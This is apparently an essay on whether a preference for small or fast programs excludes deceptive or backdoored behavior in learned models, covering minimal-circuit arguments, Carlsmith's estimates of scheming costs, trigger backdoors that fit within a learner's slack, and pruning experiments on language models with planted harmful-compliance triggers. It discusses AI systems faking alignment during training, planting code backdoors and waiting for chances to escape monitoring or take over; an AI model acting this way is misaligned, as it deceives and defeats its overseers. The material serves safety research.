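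We might also try to shrink the circuit by removing the part of Paul that recognizes training questions. The person who proposed the example replied that if Paul's mind is a neural network, this part may also contribute to his ordinary answers, in which case we couldn't remove it. But the example requires an unusual task, in which the agent already exists in the world and expects someone to predict it.

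### Small circuits that learn

Hubinger proposed a more general counterexample in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). Suppose a circuit receives a set of labeled images, followed by a new image to label in the same way. The labels might separate cats from dogs in one set and healthy cells from diseased ones in the next. For a few tasks like this, the smallest circuit might store a rule for each. But every added task requires gates for another rule, while one learning procedure can serve for all of them. If a rule takes 100,000 gates and a learning procedure takes 10 million, the learning procedure is smaller for any collection of more than 100 tasks.

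The smallest circuit may then search for a *policy*, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, and run the one it finds. This need not be the smallest policy, because a search that stops at the first policy to fit the examples may need fewer gates than one that looks for the smallest. Finding the smallest is NP-hard for many classes of rules. Hubinger expects a search that uses few gates to favor policies that are simple to specify. Such a policy might be a general planner with a simple goal, and most simple goals are not what the circuit's designers intended. If being selected serves the planner's goal, the planner will perform well on the examples whatever that goal is.

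Hubinger's formal argument starts with a set of tasks, T, and the smallest circuit, C, whose average score over T reaches some threshold. He assumes that C works by searching for a policy, and that on at least one task in T, the policy it finds is deceptive. He then combines T into one large task, which draws a task from T at random and runs it. A circuit's expected score on the combined task equals its average score over T, so the same circuits reach the threshold. C is therefore a minimal circuit for the combined task too, and it runs a deceptive policy whenever the draw selects a task where it finds one.

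A commenter noticed that this proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" or the fact that C performs a search. If C has *any* property on one task in T, the combined task has a minimal circuit with that property too. So the proof shows only that a question about sets of tasks is equivalent to a question about single tasks. Hubinger agreed that the result is more general, and said he included the search to make it plausible that C would run a deceptive policy. The case against minimal circuits therefore depends on the two assumptions.

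If they hold, the removal argument fails because the deceptive policy exists only as data while the circuit works on the bad task, just as a program can run on a computer without adding to the hardware. Removing the policy would save no gates, and changing the search so that it never finds such policies might add some. Hubinger remarks that the circuit is in a sense doing its best to find a policy that solves the problem, but this doesn't make its output safe.

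Another commenter doubted that the smallest or fastest solution would search at all. People use machine learning to recognize images because they can't write a good program for it, but if such a program exists, running it would be faster than learning one. If minimization removes unnecessary reasoning about deception, it should also replace an unnecessary search with its result. With several tasks, the program could identify the task and then run the best stored policy for it.

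Hubinger replied that storing the answers takes too much space when there are enough tasks, especially if we count gates. His example was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. With enough such functions, he would be surprised if anything beat a method like gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill. The critic accepted that a table of answers would not work for an unlimited set of tasks, but still expected the best solution to be a collection of good shortcuts rather than a general search.

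Hubinger has the better case against stored answers. Even 1,000 yes-or-no labels can form 2^1000 different training sets, far too many for a circuit to store a policy for each. A circuit that handles them all must compute its response from the examples, which is learning in a broad sense. But gradient descent on a bowl-shaped function is also learning in this sense, and it produces only a number. The argument works only if the circuit runs a search whose results include planners with their own goals, and nobody has shown that the smallest circuit for any natural set of tasks contains such a search.

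In 2021, Christiano called Hubinger's argument "a reasonably convincing negative answer" to the question of whether minimal circuits are free of daemons. He asked whether the search for small circuits can itself be responsible for deception, or is always an "innocent bystander" to deception caused by something else, such as an unsafe search inside the circuit. In the second case, penalizing computation could still help if developers can get the inner search to apply the same penalty. In 2024, Hubinger wrote that he had once thought a preference for small circuits might exclude deception, but no longer thought so.

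### The smallest program and the fastest program

Much of this debate treats "smallest" and "fastest" as nearly the same thing. They are close for circuits but can be very different for ordinary programs. A circuit without loops uses every gate once for each input, so the number of gates is also the total number of operations. (If gates can work at the same time, the delay depends on the circuit's *depth*, the length of its longest chain of gates.) A two-line program, however, can repeat a calculation a billion times, while a much longer program that contains a table of a billion answers can look one up almost immediately.

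A behavior can therefore add a lot to a program's length but little to its running time, or the reverse. Suppose that a filter searches each message for *blue heron* and, if it finds the phrase, runs a 10,000-bit routine that helps the scammer. The phrase never occurs in training, so only the search adds running time there, but a penalty on length counts the whole routine. If the filter instead determines whether it is still in training by a calculation that takes many steps but has a short description, the calculation adds few bits but may add a lot of time.

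*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) compares three programs that all plan how to achieve a goal and know that training and an outside world exist. The honest program stores a good approximation of the training goal and pursues it. One deceptive program also stores this approximation, along with a simple goal of its own and a check for whether training is over. The check might look for the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge, because developers who can't factor the number can't fake this signal in a test. The other deceptive program stores only its own simple goal, so in every training episode it has to work out that it should perform well for now and what counts as performing well.

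The table gives made-up lengths for the parts in which the programs differ. They are based on 10,000 bits for the training goal, 100 bits for the simple goal and 500 bits for the check.

| Program | Bits | Extra steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10,000 | 0 |
| Deceptive, with a check | 10,600 | 1,000 |
| Deceptive, works out the training goal | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The program with the check is both longer and slower than the honest one, so the removal argument excludes it whether the learner minimizes bits or steps. The program that works out the training goal is slower than the honest program but 9,900 bits shorter. Its deceptive reasoning replaces stored information, so removing the reasoning would require adding that information back. A learner that minimizes length would therefore choose it over the honest program.

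If the learner minimizes a weighted sum of bits and steps, the weights determine which program it selects. With the numbers in the table, the two programs tie when one bit counts as much as about 101 steps. The honest program has the lower total if a bit counts as much as 50 steps, and the deceptive one does if it counts as much as 1,000. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior* argues that storing a fact usually adds less to this sum than working it out again, because a search has to consider many wrong candidates, but its author calls this intuition vague. The argument is weaker for a program that can remember things between episodes, because it can work out the training goal once and then look it up.

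Minimizing steps alone would favor the honest program, but Hubinger points out that a strong enough preference for speed leads to a lookup table, which generalizes badly. A useful learner therefore also needs some preference for short programs, which favors the shorter deceptive program. Minimizing the number of gates combines the two preferences, since it is a kind of description length as well as a measure of computation. In the example, the deceptive circuit might need a million gates to work out the training goal, while the honest circuit might need only about 10,000 to store it, so the honest circuit would be smaller. Hubinger doesn't know whether circuit size balances the two preferences correctly in general.

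The time limit can also leave room for misbehavior. Suppose 90% of messages are easy and take a filter 10 steps, while the rest are hard and take 1,000. If the only limit is 1,000 steps per message, the filter can spend up to 990 steps on a hidden plan on each easy message. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* recommends penalizing the *average* time instead. Without hidden planning, the average is 109 steps. A hidden plan that takes 100 steps on each easy message raises it to 199.

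*Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) defines misbehavior so that it never contributes to good performance. This makes misbehavior wasteful by definition, but the program that uses the fewest resources may still misbehave. According to a footnote, ruling this out also requires the learner's search to include a counterpart that does the same useful work and does nothing where the other program misbehaves. Otherwise, the learner has no version of the program without the misbehavior to choose.

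By late 2022, researchers were discussing the conjecture that, for any set of tasks that don't require deception, a program that is the fastest, by a suitable measure, of those reaching a given level of performance is not deceptive. The reason is again that a deceptive program has to work out why it should do the task as well as plan how to do it.

The conjecture needs a fixed model of computation, because the fastest program on one kind of machine may not be the fastest on another. For example, checking whether a string of length N consists of some zeros followed by equally many ones takes time proportional to N log N on a Turing machine with one tape, but only N on a machine with two. Hubinger's argument about circuits that learn is a more serious difficulty, because a search that finds a program as quickly as possible usually doesn't look for the fastest one.

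### How much deception costs

Even if deception always takes extra computation, the amount may be small. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) estimates it in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might pretend to share their developers' goals during training to gain power later. He calls such systems schemers. They have to work out that performing well in training serves their goals, and keep checking for a good opportunity to escape or take over. Some may also undermine their developers in the meantime, for example by putting backdoors into code, and avoiding getting caught takes further effort.

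Carlsmith expects that a schemer can fairly easily decide to perform well. Recognizing a real opportunity may be much harder if developers monitor the system closely and set traps for it. He compares this to planning a coup in a surveillance state where the police keep trying to trick people into revealing such plans. A schemer that thinks too much about opportunities does worse at its task, but one that waits too long gives humans more time to make AI safe.

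Carlsmith makes a rough estimate for a network that performs at most 10,000 sequential steps per input. If deciding to perform well takes ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the available computation. He compares this with the possible saving from a simpler goal, using Hubinger's notion of simplicity as the length of the code for an algorithm. A network with a trillion parameters may already represent concepts like honesty, so he assumes that pointing to one as a goal takes at most a millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001%. He therefore guesses that the extra computation outweighs the saving from the simpler goal.

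He calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". A network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with useful work, or store its decision instead of making it again for every input. The two percentages also measure different things, so the thousandfold difference between them doesn't show which matters more for learning. And a standard neural network has a fixed number of layers and parameters, so removing the reasoning wouldn't make it smaller or faster. It would only free some capacity, which might improve performance.

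Carlsmith concludes that both effects could easily be negligible compared with the effects of other choices, such as when developers stop training or how much space they give a model to write out its reasoning. A 0.1% saving excludes schemers only if selection is sensitive to a difference that small.

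## What slack lets through

The removal argument needs an exact minimum, which efficient learners usually are not guaranteed to find. Suppose its other three premises hold, so that for every solution with a given unwanted behavior, there is a smaller solution without it. Whether a learner with slack excludes the behavior then depends on how the slack compares with the behavior's overhead.

### Comparing slack with overhead

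Let s be the size of the smallest clean solution, meaning one without the behavior, and let s + r be the size of the smallest solution that has it. Then r is the behavior's overhead. Suppose the learner may output any solution of size up to A(s). If s + r is at most A(s), at least one permitted solution has the behavior. Otherwise none does. The learner therefore excludes the behavior exactly when

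s + r > A(s).

For an exact minimum, A(s) = s, and any positive overhead is enough.

With additive slack, A(s) = s + c, the learner excludes every behavior that adds more than c bits to the hypothesis, however large the task is. With a constant factor, A(s) = k·s, it is only guaranteed to exclude behaviors that add more than (k − 1)·s bits, a threshold that grows with the task. A learner that gets within 1% of the minimum has 100 bits to spare on a 10,000-bit rule and ten million on a billion-bit one. The code that recognizes a phrase and changes the answer is about as long in both cases, so this kind of guarantee excludes less as tasks get more complex. With polynomial slack, such as A(s) = s², the number of extra bits allowed is soon far larger than the rule itself.

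The full Occam limit, (n · size(c))^α · m^β, also grows with the sample size m whenever β is above 0. With β = 1/2, four times as many examples allow hypotheses twice as long. The extra data lowers the bound on the error, but the longer hypotheses have room for more unwanted behavior.

Additive slack would be the most useful kind, but efficient learners often can't guarantee it. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time learner can always get within a constant factor of the length of the shortest consistent conjunction, or within any fixed power of the size of the smallest consistent automaton.

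### A trigger that costs 100 bits

Suppose the smallest clean filter takes 10,000 bits, and 100 more bits add a trigger that delivers any message containing a certain phrase. The table shows how many such triggers fit within various size limits.

| Limit on the hypothesis | Size limit | Spare bits | Triggers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | 10,000 bits | 0 | 0 |
| 50 bits above the minimum | 10,050 bits | 50 | 0 |
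| Twice the minimum | 20,000 bits | 10,000 | 100 |
| Square of the minimum | 100 million bits | 99,990,000 | 999,900 |

The sample is unlikely to contain the trigger phrase. If the phrase occurs in one message in a billion, the probability that a million examples include it is about 0.001. If they don't include it, the filter with the trigger fits the sample as well as the clean one does. The error of the filter with the trigger is 10^(−9), ten million times smaller than an ε of 0.01.

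A looser limit requires more data for the same guarantee, and a larger sample can include a trigger that a smaller one would miss. With the quadratic limit and ε = δ = 0.01, the Occam's razor theorem requires about 6.9 billion examples, and a sample that large has a 99.9% chance of containing the phrase. But a phrase that occurs in one message in a trillion would still have a 99.3% chance of being absent. In general, a learner can infer little from m examples about anything much rarer than one in m.

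The overhead in a real case may be far below 1% of the whole. Carlsmith considers a network with a trillion parameters that already represents about 2^50 concepts, any of which could become its goal. Since 50 bits are enough to identify any one of them, he estimates that, at one parameter per bit, pointing to an honest goal takes at most about 50 more parameters than pointing to the simplest goal that would motivate scheming, or one twenty-billionth of the network. The unwanted solution is the smaller one here, so the removal argument fails. An exact minimizer would pick the schemer, and a learner with 50 parameters of slack could output either.

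Such small differences also depend on the language. Any general-purpose programming language can run another's programs through an interpreter of fixed length. If the two interpreters, one for each direction, total 2,000 bits, a behavior's overhead can differ between the languages by up to 2,000 bits. Carlsmith notes that people often ignore this constant, and that it isn't clear when it matters. It matters for the trigger, because its 100 bits of overhead in one language could be zero or negative in another.

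### Good rules with bad copies

Filters with secret phrases are one example of a rule with chosen exceptions. In any class closed under exception lists, we can take a good rule, choose a small set of instances, and write a rule in the same class that gives the opposite answer on exactly those instances. For circuits, *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory* (Wyeth and Sturtivant, 2023) gives an upper bound of two added gates per input bit for each chosen instance. Recognizing a message of n bits takes at most n "not" gates and n − 1 gates to combine the results, and one more gate changes the answer. With 30 features, each instance adds at most 60 gates.

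We can build this into a learner. Let L be any Occam algorithm that outputs circuits, and let E be ten messages that a scammer has chosen. A second learner, L′, runs L and then changes the answer to "deliver" for every message in E that isn't in the sample. Its output still fits every sample, takes little extra time to compute and has at most 600 more gates, which a somewhat higher α allows. L′ is therefore also an Occam algorithm, with the same kind of guarantee as L. If the ten messages are common under D, the sample probably contains them, and L′ then keeps L's answers for them.

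Another result by Wyeth and Sturtivant shows how much an exact minimizer gains from having no spare gates. Their predictor goes through all 2^n instances in a fixed order, predicts each label with the smallest circuit that fits the labels so far, and then learns the correct label. Leaving aside ties, where equally small circuits disagree and which they count separately, the predictor is wrong at most g times if the target has g gates. Each wrong prediction means that no circuit of the current minimum size fits the new label, so the minimum rises by at least one gate, and it can never rise above g. For a target with 1,000 gates and 30 features, the limit is 1,000 mistakes in about 1.07 billion messages. The proof makes no assumption about how often each message arrives.

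With 60 gates of slack, this limit disappears. At every step, the learner could take the smallest circuit that fits the labels seen so far and add up to 60 gates to make it wrong on the next message. Every circuit would be consistent with those labels and within 60 gates of the minimum, but every prediction would be wrong.

The construction also works for neural networks. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) studies networks whose connections are either on or off. One group of neurons computes the clean rule, a second group outputs 1 on the examples that should get the opposite label, and two final layers reverse the answer wherever the second group outputs 1. For 1,000 exceptions in a sample of a million, the main term in the number of extra weights is about 11,400, or 11 per exception, though the remaining terms can be large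 at this scale. The main term is this small partly because the second group may output anything on messages outside the sample.

In that work the exceptions come from wrong labels in the data, so even the smallest network that fits the data must include them. If 1% of labels are wrong at random and the sample is large, that network also mislabels about 1% of new messages. Exact minimality excludes only machinery that isn't needed to fit the sample, and some machinery is needed to fit the wrong labels.

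These constructions show that the definition permits outputs with unwanted behavior, but not that such outputs are likely. Someone had to give L′ its list of messages, and a learner that nobody designed to produce unwanted behavior may never use its slack this way.

### What a learner with slack still excludes

Two kinds of behavior are still excluded. The first is anything that causes errors with a total probability above ε. If the sample is large enough for the theorem, then with probability at least 1 − δ, a filter's triggers together affect no more than an ε share of the mail, however many triggers there are. This protection depends on the assumption that new mail comes from D.

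The second is any behavior whose overhead exceeds the slack. If the limit is twice the minimum, the 10,000-bit filter has no room for an addition that takes 15,000 bits, even if that addition would never act on mail from D. This exclusion doesn't depend on probabilities, and it still holds if the mail changes later.

Excluding a behavior this way requires a lower bound on its overhead, which is much harder to establish than an upper bound. We can prove an upper bound of 100 bits by writing the behavior in 100 bits, but to prove a lower bound of 15,000 we have to rule out every shorter way of combining the behavior with the task. Suppose a backdoor needs a 9,000-bit routine for reading links, plus 6,000 bits of its own. If the clean filter already contains that routine, the backdoor can share it, and its overhead drops to 6,000 bits, which fits within the 10,000 spare bits.

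### Weighting hypotheses by size

A defender of approximate simplicity can reply that a learner can favor smaller hypotheses among those permitted. Suppose it picks at random from the hypotheses that fit the sample, with probability proportional to 2^(−size). A particular hypothesis with r extra bits is then 2^r times less likely to be picked than the clean one. For the 100-bit trigger, the ratio is about 8 × 10^(−31), which looks as good as exclusion.

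But there are many possible triggers. Suppose 20 of the 100 bits hold the instruction "deliver any message that contains the following phrase" and the other 80 specify the phrase. There are 2^80 phrases, and almost none of them occur in the sample. Together, the filters with one such trigger have nearly 2^80 · 2^(−100) = 2^(−20) times the weight of the clean filter, or about a millionth. The number of possible phrases cancels the 80 bits needed to specify one, so the ratio depends only on the length of the instruction. In a language where the instruction took five bits, the ratio would be about 1 in 32.

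The factor of 2^(−100) applies to a phrase named in advance, while 2^(−20) applies to the existence of at least one backdoor of this type. The larger factor is the relevant one for a scammer who can inspect the finished filter or try many phrases on it, because the scammer can choose the phrase afterward.

Wyeth and Sturtivant's weighting for circuits handles the number of additions differently. They suggest choosing a size of g gates with probability 2^(−(g+1)) and then picking any circuit of that size with equal probability. All the ways of appending r gates to a clean circuit then have a combined weight of roughly 2^(−r) times that of the clean circuit, however many ways there are. However, a trigger that responds to a combination of ten features needs only about 11 gates, and all the ways of appending 11 gates together have about 1/2,000 of the clean circuit's weight.

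More examples don't change these ratios unless they contain the trigger, because both filters still fit them. The weighting does limit the total error over time. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, considers a predictor that averages over all hypotheses by weight. If the true rule is deterministic and starts with weight w, the probabilities that the predictor gives to wrong answers sum over all time to at most ln(1/w).

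To prove this, let p be the share of the remaining weight at each step that belongs to hypotheses with the correct answer. The others drop out, so the remaining weight is multiplied by p. It never falls below w, because the true rule never drops out. The product of all the p's is therefore at least w, and the sum of all the −ln p is at most ln(1/w). Since 1 − p is never greater than −ln p, the sum of all the 1 − p is also at most ln(1/w).

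For a 10,000-bit rule with weight 2^(−10,000), the limit is 6,931. Unlike the Occam's razor theorem, this bound doesn't require independent examples or an unchanging distribution. It would apply even if scammers adapted their messages every day, as long as the filter learned the correct label after each message. But it limits only the total, so much of that total could fall on a few very important messages.

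*Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (2015) uses "all ravens are black" as an example of a rule without exceptions, with weights based on program length. If no nonblack raven ever appears, the probability the predictor assigns to the rule tends to 1 as observations accumulate, even though endlessly many programs print black ravens for a while and then a white one. This is reassuring about exceptions that would eventually appear, but it doesn't cover a trigger phrase that never arrives, because a program that would mishandle the phrase makes no false prediction about the mail that does arrive.

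A learner can also favor small rules without measuring size. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) analyzes a learner that redraws a network's weights at random until the network fits the data. If a much smaller network could compute the target, many of the large network's weights hardly matter, so a relatively large share of the random settings also compute the target. The learner probably draws one of them within some number of tries, τ. By the union bound over those τ networks, about ln(τ/δ)/ε examples are enough. Harel and colleagues extend this to data with wrong labels and find that random consistent networks predict almost as well as the smallest one.

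Under this kind of sampling, each on-or-off weight that must have a particular value for a trigger to work halves the trigger's share of the settings. This is the same discount as 2^(−r), with the same caution about the number of possible triggers. Both papers prove results about error, but neither bounds the chance that the sampled network has a rare trigger.

### Gates, bits and running time

The theorem counts bits, while much of the debate about unwanted behavior concerns circuits and their gates. The two measures are close enough for the theorem to apply to circuits too. *On the Incompressibility of Truth With Application to Circuit Complexity* (2025) gives the usual encoding, which lists each gate's type and its two inputs. In a circuit with 1,000 gates and 100 features, each input is one of 1,100 gates or features, so 11 bits identify it. Two inputs and two bits for the type take 24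 bits per gate, or 24,000 bits in all. In general, g gates take about g · log g bits, up to a constant factor, provided that g is at least about as large as the number of features, n.

If a learner's circuits have at most a fixed power of the minimum number of gates, their length in bits therefore also stays within a polynomial limit, because a slightly higher power covers the logarithmic factor. *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) bounds the number of circuits with s gates on n inputs by s^(O(n+s)). With ε = δ = 0.01, about 1.7 million examples are enough for circuits of 1,000 gates. If the learner may use twice as many gates, each gate takes 26 bits and the learner needs about 3.6 million examples. A nearly minimal circuit predicts well for the same reason as a nearly minimal program, and it has the same room for triggers.

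The encoding also yields one of the few available lower bounds on overhead. In 1949, Claude Shannon proved that most functions of n bits need on the order of 2^n/n gates, because there are too few small circuits to compute them all. Suppose that a backdoor, once triggered, answers according to a table with an arbitrary entry for each combination of 20 bits. There are 2^(1,048,576) such tables. Circuits of up to 30,000 gates take at most 32 bits per gate, or 960,000 bits, so they can compute only a tiny fraction of the tables. If the clean filter has 10,000 gates and the learner may use 20,000, the size limit excludes almost every backdoor of this type. But the backdoors a scammer would want are mostly simple, so this argument does not rule them out.

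Running time is different because fast programs are plentiful. A program can store all its answers in a tree and follow one branch for each feature, which takes about 30 steps for 30 features. Each of the 2^(2^30) possible rules has a program like this, so a limit of about 30 steps doesn't narrow the choice and gives no useful sample bound. Hubinger similarly argues in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that circuit size can define a probability distribution over programs but running time alone can't, because too many programs share the same running time.

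A limit on length doesn't limit running time either. The sample bound in Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2021), *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks*, depends only on the length of the shortest program for the target. They assume some time limit so that the learner's search is computable, but it can be as large as 2^(2^(2^n)) steps. An exercise in Kearns and Vazirani's *Occam's Razor* shows that if hypotheses don't have to be quick to evaluate, circuits of polynomial size become efficiently learnable, because the learner can output its sample with instructions to find and apply the smallest circuit that fits it. The text of this hypothesis is long, but it always behaves like some small circuit, so the counting argument still works.

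One extra bit of slack in program length can make an enormous difference to how much computation a permitted program performs. In *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013) study the least time a program needs to output a given string if the program could be shortened by at most b bits. For some sequences of strings, this time grows faster than any computable function, but allowing one more bit of redundancy brings it down to something computable.

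The choice of size measure is therefore crucial when the unwanted behavior is extra computation, such as hidden planning. A program at most twice as long as the shortest might run a short planning routine for billions of steps. A circuit uses each gate once per input, so a circuit at most twice the size of the smallest performs at most twice as many operations. Its hidden planning can't take more operations than the smallest circuit needs for the whole task.

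## Evidence from trained neural networks

A *neural network* computes its output from an input and a large set of adjustable numbers, its *weights*. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to reduce the network's errors on the sample. The number of weights normally stays fixed, so training doesn't obviously search for a small hypothesis. Large networks can memorize random labels, yet they often predict new cases well. The Occam's razor theorem can help explain this only if trained networks have much shorter descriptions than their number of weights suggests.

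### Bounds for compressed language models

A *language model* is a network that predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. LLaMA2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, has about seven billion weights. *Quantization* rounds each weight to one of a few values. With four values, each weight takes two bits, so the whole model takes about 14 billion bits. Amber, a public collection of text, has 1.2 trillion tokens, or about 86 for every bit of the model, so the quantized model is a short hypothesis relative to this much data.

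Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, used this fact to bound the model's expected loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

loss on the sample + Δ · √((C · ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

where C is the length of the compressed model in bits, m is the number of tokens and Δ is the range of possible losses. As in the Occam's razor theorem, the penalty depends on the length of the hypothesis relative to the data. The square root appears because even a good model makes mistakes on its own sample, as the target does when labels are noisy.

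If the loss is the share of tokens that the model's top guess gets wrong, Δ is 1. The penalty is then about 6 percentage points for a model described in 14 billion bits, and about 20 for LLaMA2-70B, which takes 140 billion. Lotfi and colleagues bound this error at 47.5% for the smaller model and 58.3% for the larger, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The larger model predicts the sample better but has a worse bound because its description is about ten times as long.

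These bounds reflect more than word frequencies. The bound for a small GPT-2 model is 7.6 bits per token, while the bounds for simple statistical models that look only at the last few tokens are all 10.5 or higher.

Tokens in a text aren't independent, so the proof can't multiply probabilities as the original one does. Its bound covers a narrower case, in which the contexts stay as they are in the sample and only the next token after each one is redrawn. If a trigger phrase never appears in those contexts, the bound doesn't cover the model's response to it.

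Quantization also uses the same number of bits for every weight, whether or not the weight stores anything useful. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a network by how to train it. A *student* network generates many batches of training text, using random numbers that anyone can reproduce. A *teacher* network, which learns from real data, picks one of these batches for the student to train on. The list of picks completely describes the student, because it is enough to repeat the student's training exactly. Each pick takes few bits when the student's predictions are already close to the teacher's.

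For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed computing budget, this description takes about one bit per weight, or 0.05 bits per training token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the main penalty in the bound is about 0.5 bits per token, compared with 2.2 for a description of four bits per weight. In 2025, Finzi and colleagues used four-bit quantization to get the previous best bounds. The new bounds are better than four-bit quantization could give even if rounding did no damage.

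Qiu and colleagues also found that the number of bits per weight falls as models grow, so their bounds improve with scale. At a fixed level of performance, larger models had shorter total descriptions, so the number of weights is a poor measure of a network's complexity.

A compression bound applies to the compressed model, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that it may not hold for the original. Testing both models can show whether their average accuracy differs. Tests are less likely to reveal differences in rare behavior, such as a trigger that the original might have and the compressed model lacks.

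### A bias toward simple rules

These networks have short descriptions, but that doesn't explain why training finds such networks. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied this on a small problem with seven yes-or-no features, which give 128 instances and 2^128 possible rules. They drew random weights for a network 100 million times, recorded which rule each network computed, and measured the rule's complexity by how much a standard compression method shortened its list of 128 labels.

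A given simple rule came up far more often than a given complex one. Each extra bit of complexity roughly halves the probability of a particular rule, but it also doubles the number of rules. These effects nearly cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to compute a rule of any level of complexity. By contrast, a rule picked at random from all possible rules is almost certain to be complex.

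Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 labels and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 rules fit any such sample, and most of them predict the remaining labels no better than chance. The trained networks did well on simple targets and poorly on very complex ones. When training started from larger random weights, which weakens the bias toward simple rules, the networks did much worse on simple targets. The simplest rules were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average rule, but that no longer offset the number of complex rules.

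Another of their experiments connects this bias to the size limit in the Occam's razor theorem. They excluded every rule above a complexity limit and gradually raised the limit. The error of a learner that picks a consistent rule at random grew in proportion to the limit, as the theorem's bound does. The error of the strongly biased network hardly changed once the limit was high enough to include the target, so the bias largely removed the need for a tight limit.

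However, it doesn't make the network learn the simplest consistent rule. Training from 1,000 random starting points led to many different rules, and the most common one was typically simpler than the target, so it was wrong on some instances. Keinath-Esmail and Louis call this a "softer, exponential bias".

A softer bias allows exceptions for the same reason that weighting hypotheses by size does. If each additional bit exactly halves a rule's probability and an exception takes seven bits to specify, the rules with one exception among the 64 unseen instances are together half as likely as the rule with no exceptions.

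The evidence from larger problems is less direct because the systems are too big for the full calculation. An earlier version of the work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), reports that weakening the bias also hurts predictions on two standard image datasets. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that the bias is a restrictive assumption built into a particular kind of network and should not be treated as a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity.

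Even a network biased toward simple rules may not learn the rules its developers want. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue that networks first learn simple but misleading shortcuts, and move on to more complex features only when there is enough data for the better predictions to outweigh the added length of the rule. For example, if most scams in a small sample arrived at night, a filter might start by blocking everything that arrives at night.

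### Keeping weights small during training

Developers often train neural networks with *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026), weight decay determined whether networks learned a general rule or memorized their examples. Accuracy on inputs unlike the training data was 91% with weight decay throughout training and 15%, no better than chance, without it.

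Weight decay during only the first quarter of training had no effect, while an equally long period that began somewhat later worked about as well as continuous weight decay. This is good evidence that pressure toward small weights can remove memorization that the task doesn't need. But a general rule could replace the memorized answers in this case, whereas it can't replace a trigger that someone deliberately trains into a network, because it gives the wrong response to the trigger.

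*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to connect small weights with short programs. Its theorem concerns networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store each weight with fixed precision. If the shortest program for a rule has length K, the smallest total weight that such a network needs to compute the rule approaches a fixed multiple of K / log K as K grows.

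This applies only to the exact minimum. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so no training method can always find that minimum, and weight decay doesn't measure how far from it a network has stopped. We therefore can't compare that distance with the extra description length an unwanted behavior would need.

### Pruning and rare abilities

*Pruning* deletes weights or larger parts of a trained network, usually those that seem to matter least. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues found that pruning image classifiers hardly changed their average accuracy but disproportionately reduced accuracy on a small set of unusual images. If pruning affects the handling of rare cases first, it might also remove rare unwanted behavior first.

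Later work on language models gives this idea mixed support. *ACE-Compression* (2026) finds that compression most easily damages uncommon and context-dependent abilities, and can weaken them while average scores still look acceptable. Quantization generally does less damage than pruning. However, *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) compares twelve public models and finds that compression changes their capabilities "in no fixed order".

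Lotfi and colleagues found a clearer pattern in a simpler setting. They trained some models on number sequences generated by short formulas and others on random sequences, then rounded the weights more and more coarsely. The ability to reproduce the sequences declined much faster for the random ones. A random sequence has no pattern, so a model needs many bits to store it. A trigger phrase can be very short, so this result gives little reason to expect rounding to remove one.

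Pruning can also destroy behavior that people want to keep. *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026) describes a small network that solved 86.8% of test mazes. After 25% pruning, it solved none of them, although it still got 86.4% of the individual cells right. Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, found that pruning can turn a working mechanism inside a network into one that causes systematic errors. Overall accuracy may not reveal this kind of damage.

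### Pruning networks with planted triggers

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether pruning removes unwanted behavior. They trained triggers into language models with 1 to 70 billion weights, then pruned the models in five ways. They expected the triggers to disappear first, because brief extra training might store a trigger in one small part of the network, while general abilities are spread widely.

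Pruning weakened a trigger that makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Before pruning, the trigger succeeded on about 21% of requests. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text, reduced this to 10%. Removing half of another kind of layer reduced it to 7%. The models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from about 58% to between 43% and 45%.

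Pruning did not work for a trigger that makes the model's answers strongly negative in tone. The same kinds of pruning reduced this trigger's success rate from 46% to about 26%, while the MMLU score fell to about 44%. Since guessing gives about 25% on MMLU, the models lost roughly 40% of their score above chance in both cases. The first trigger lost between half and two thirds of its effect, but the negative-tone trigger lost only 43%, about the same as the loss on MMLU.

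With 90% of the network pruned, the negative trigger's success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, although the models did no better than chance on MMLU. The language model judging the answers may have misclassified some garbled ones as negative, which would explain part of this increase. Even so, making the network much smaller clearly did not reduce the unwanted behavior.

None of these pruned models tests the removal argument, because a model that has lost 40% of its general knowledge no longer performs the task to the original standard. Nobody knows how small a network can be and still meet that standard.

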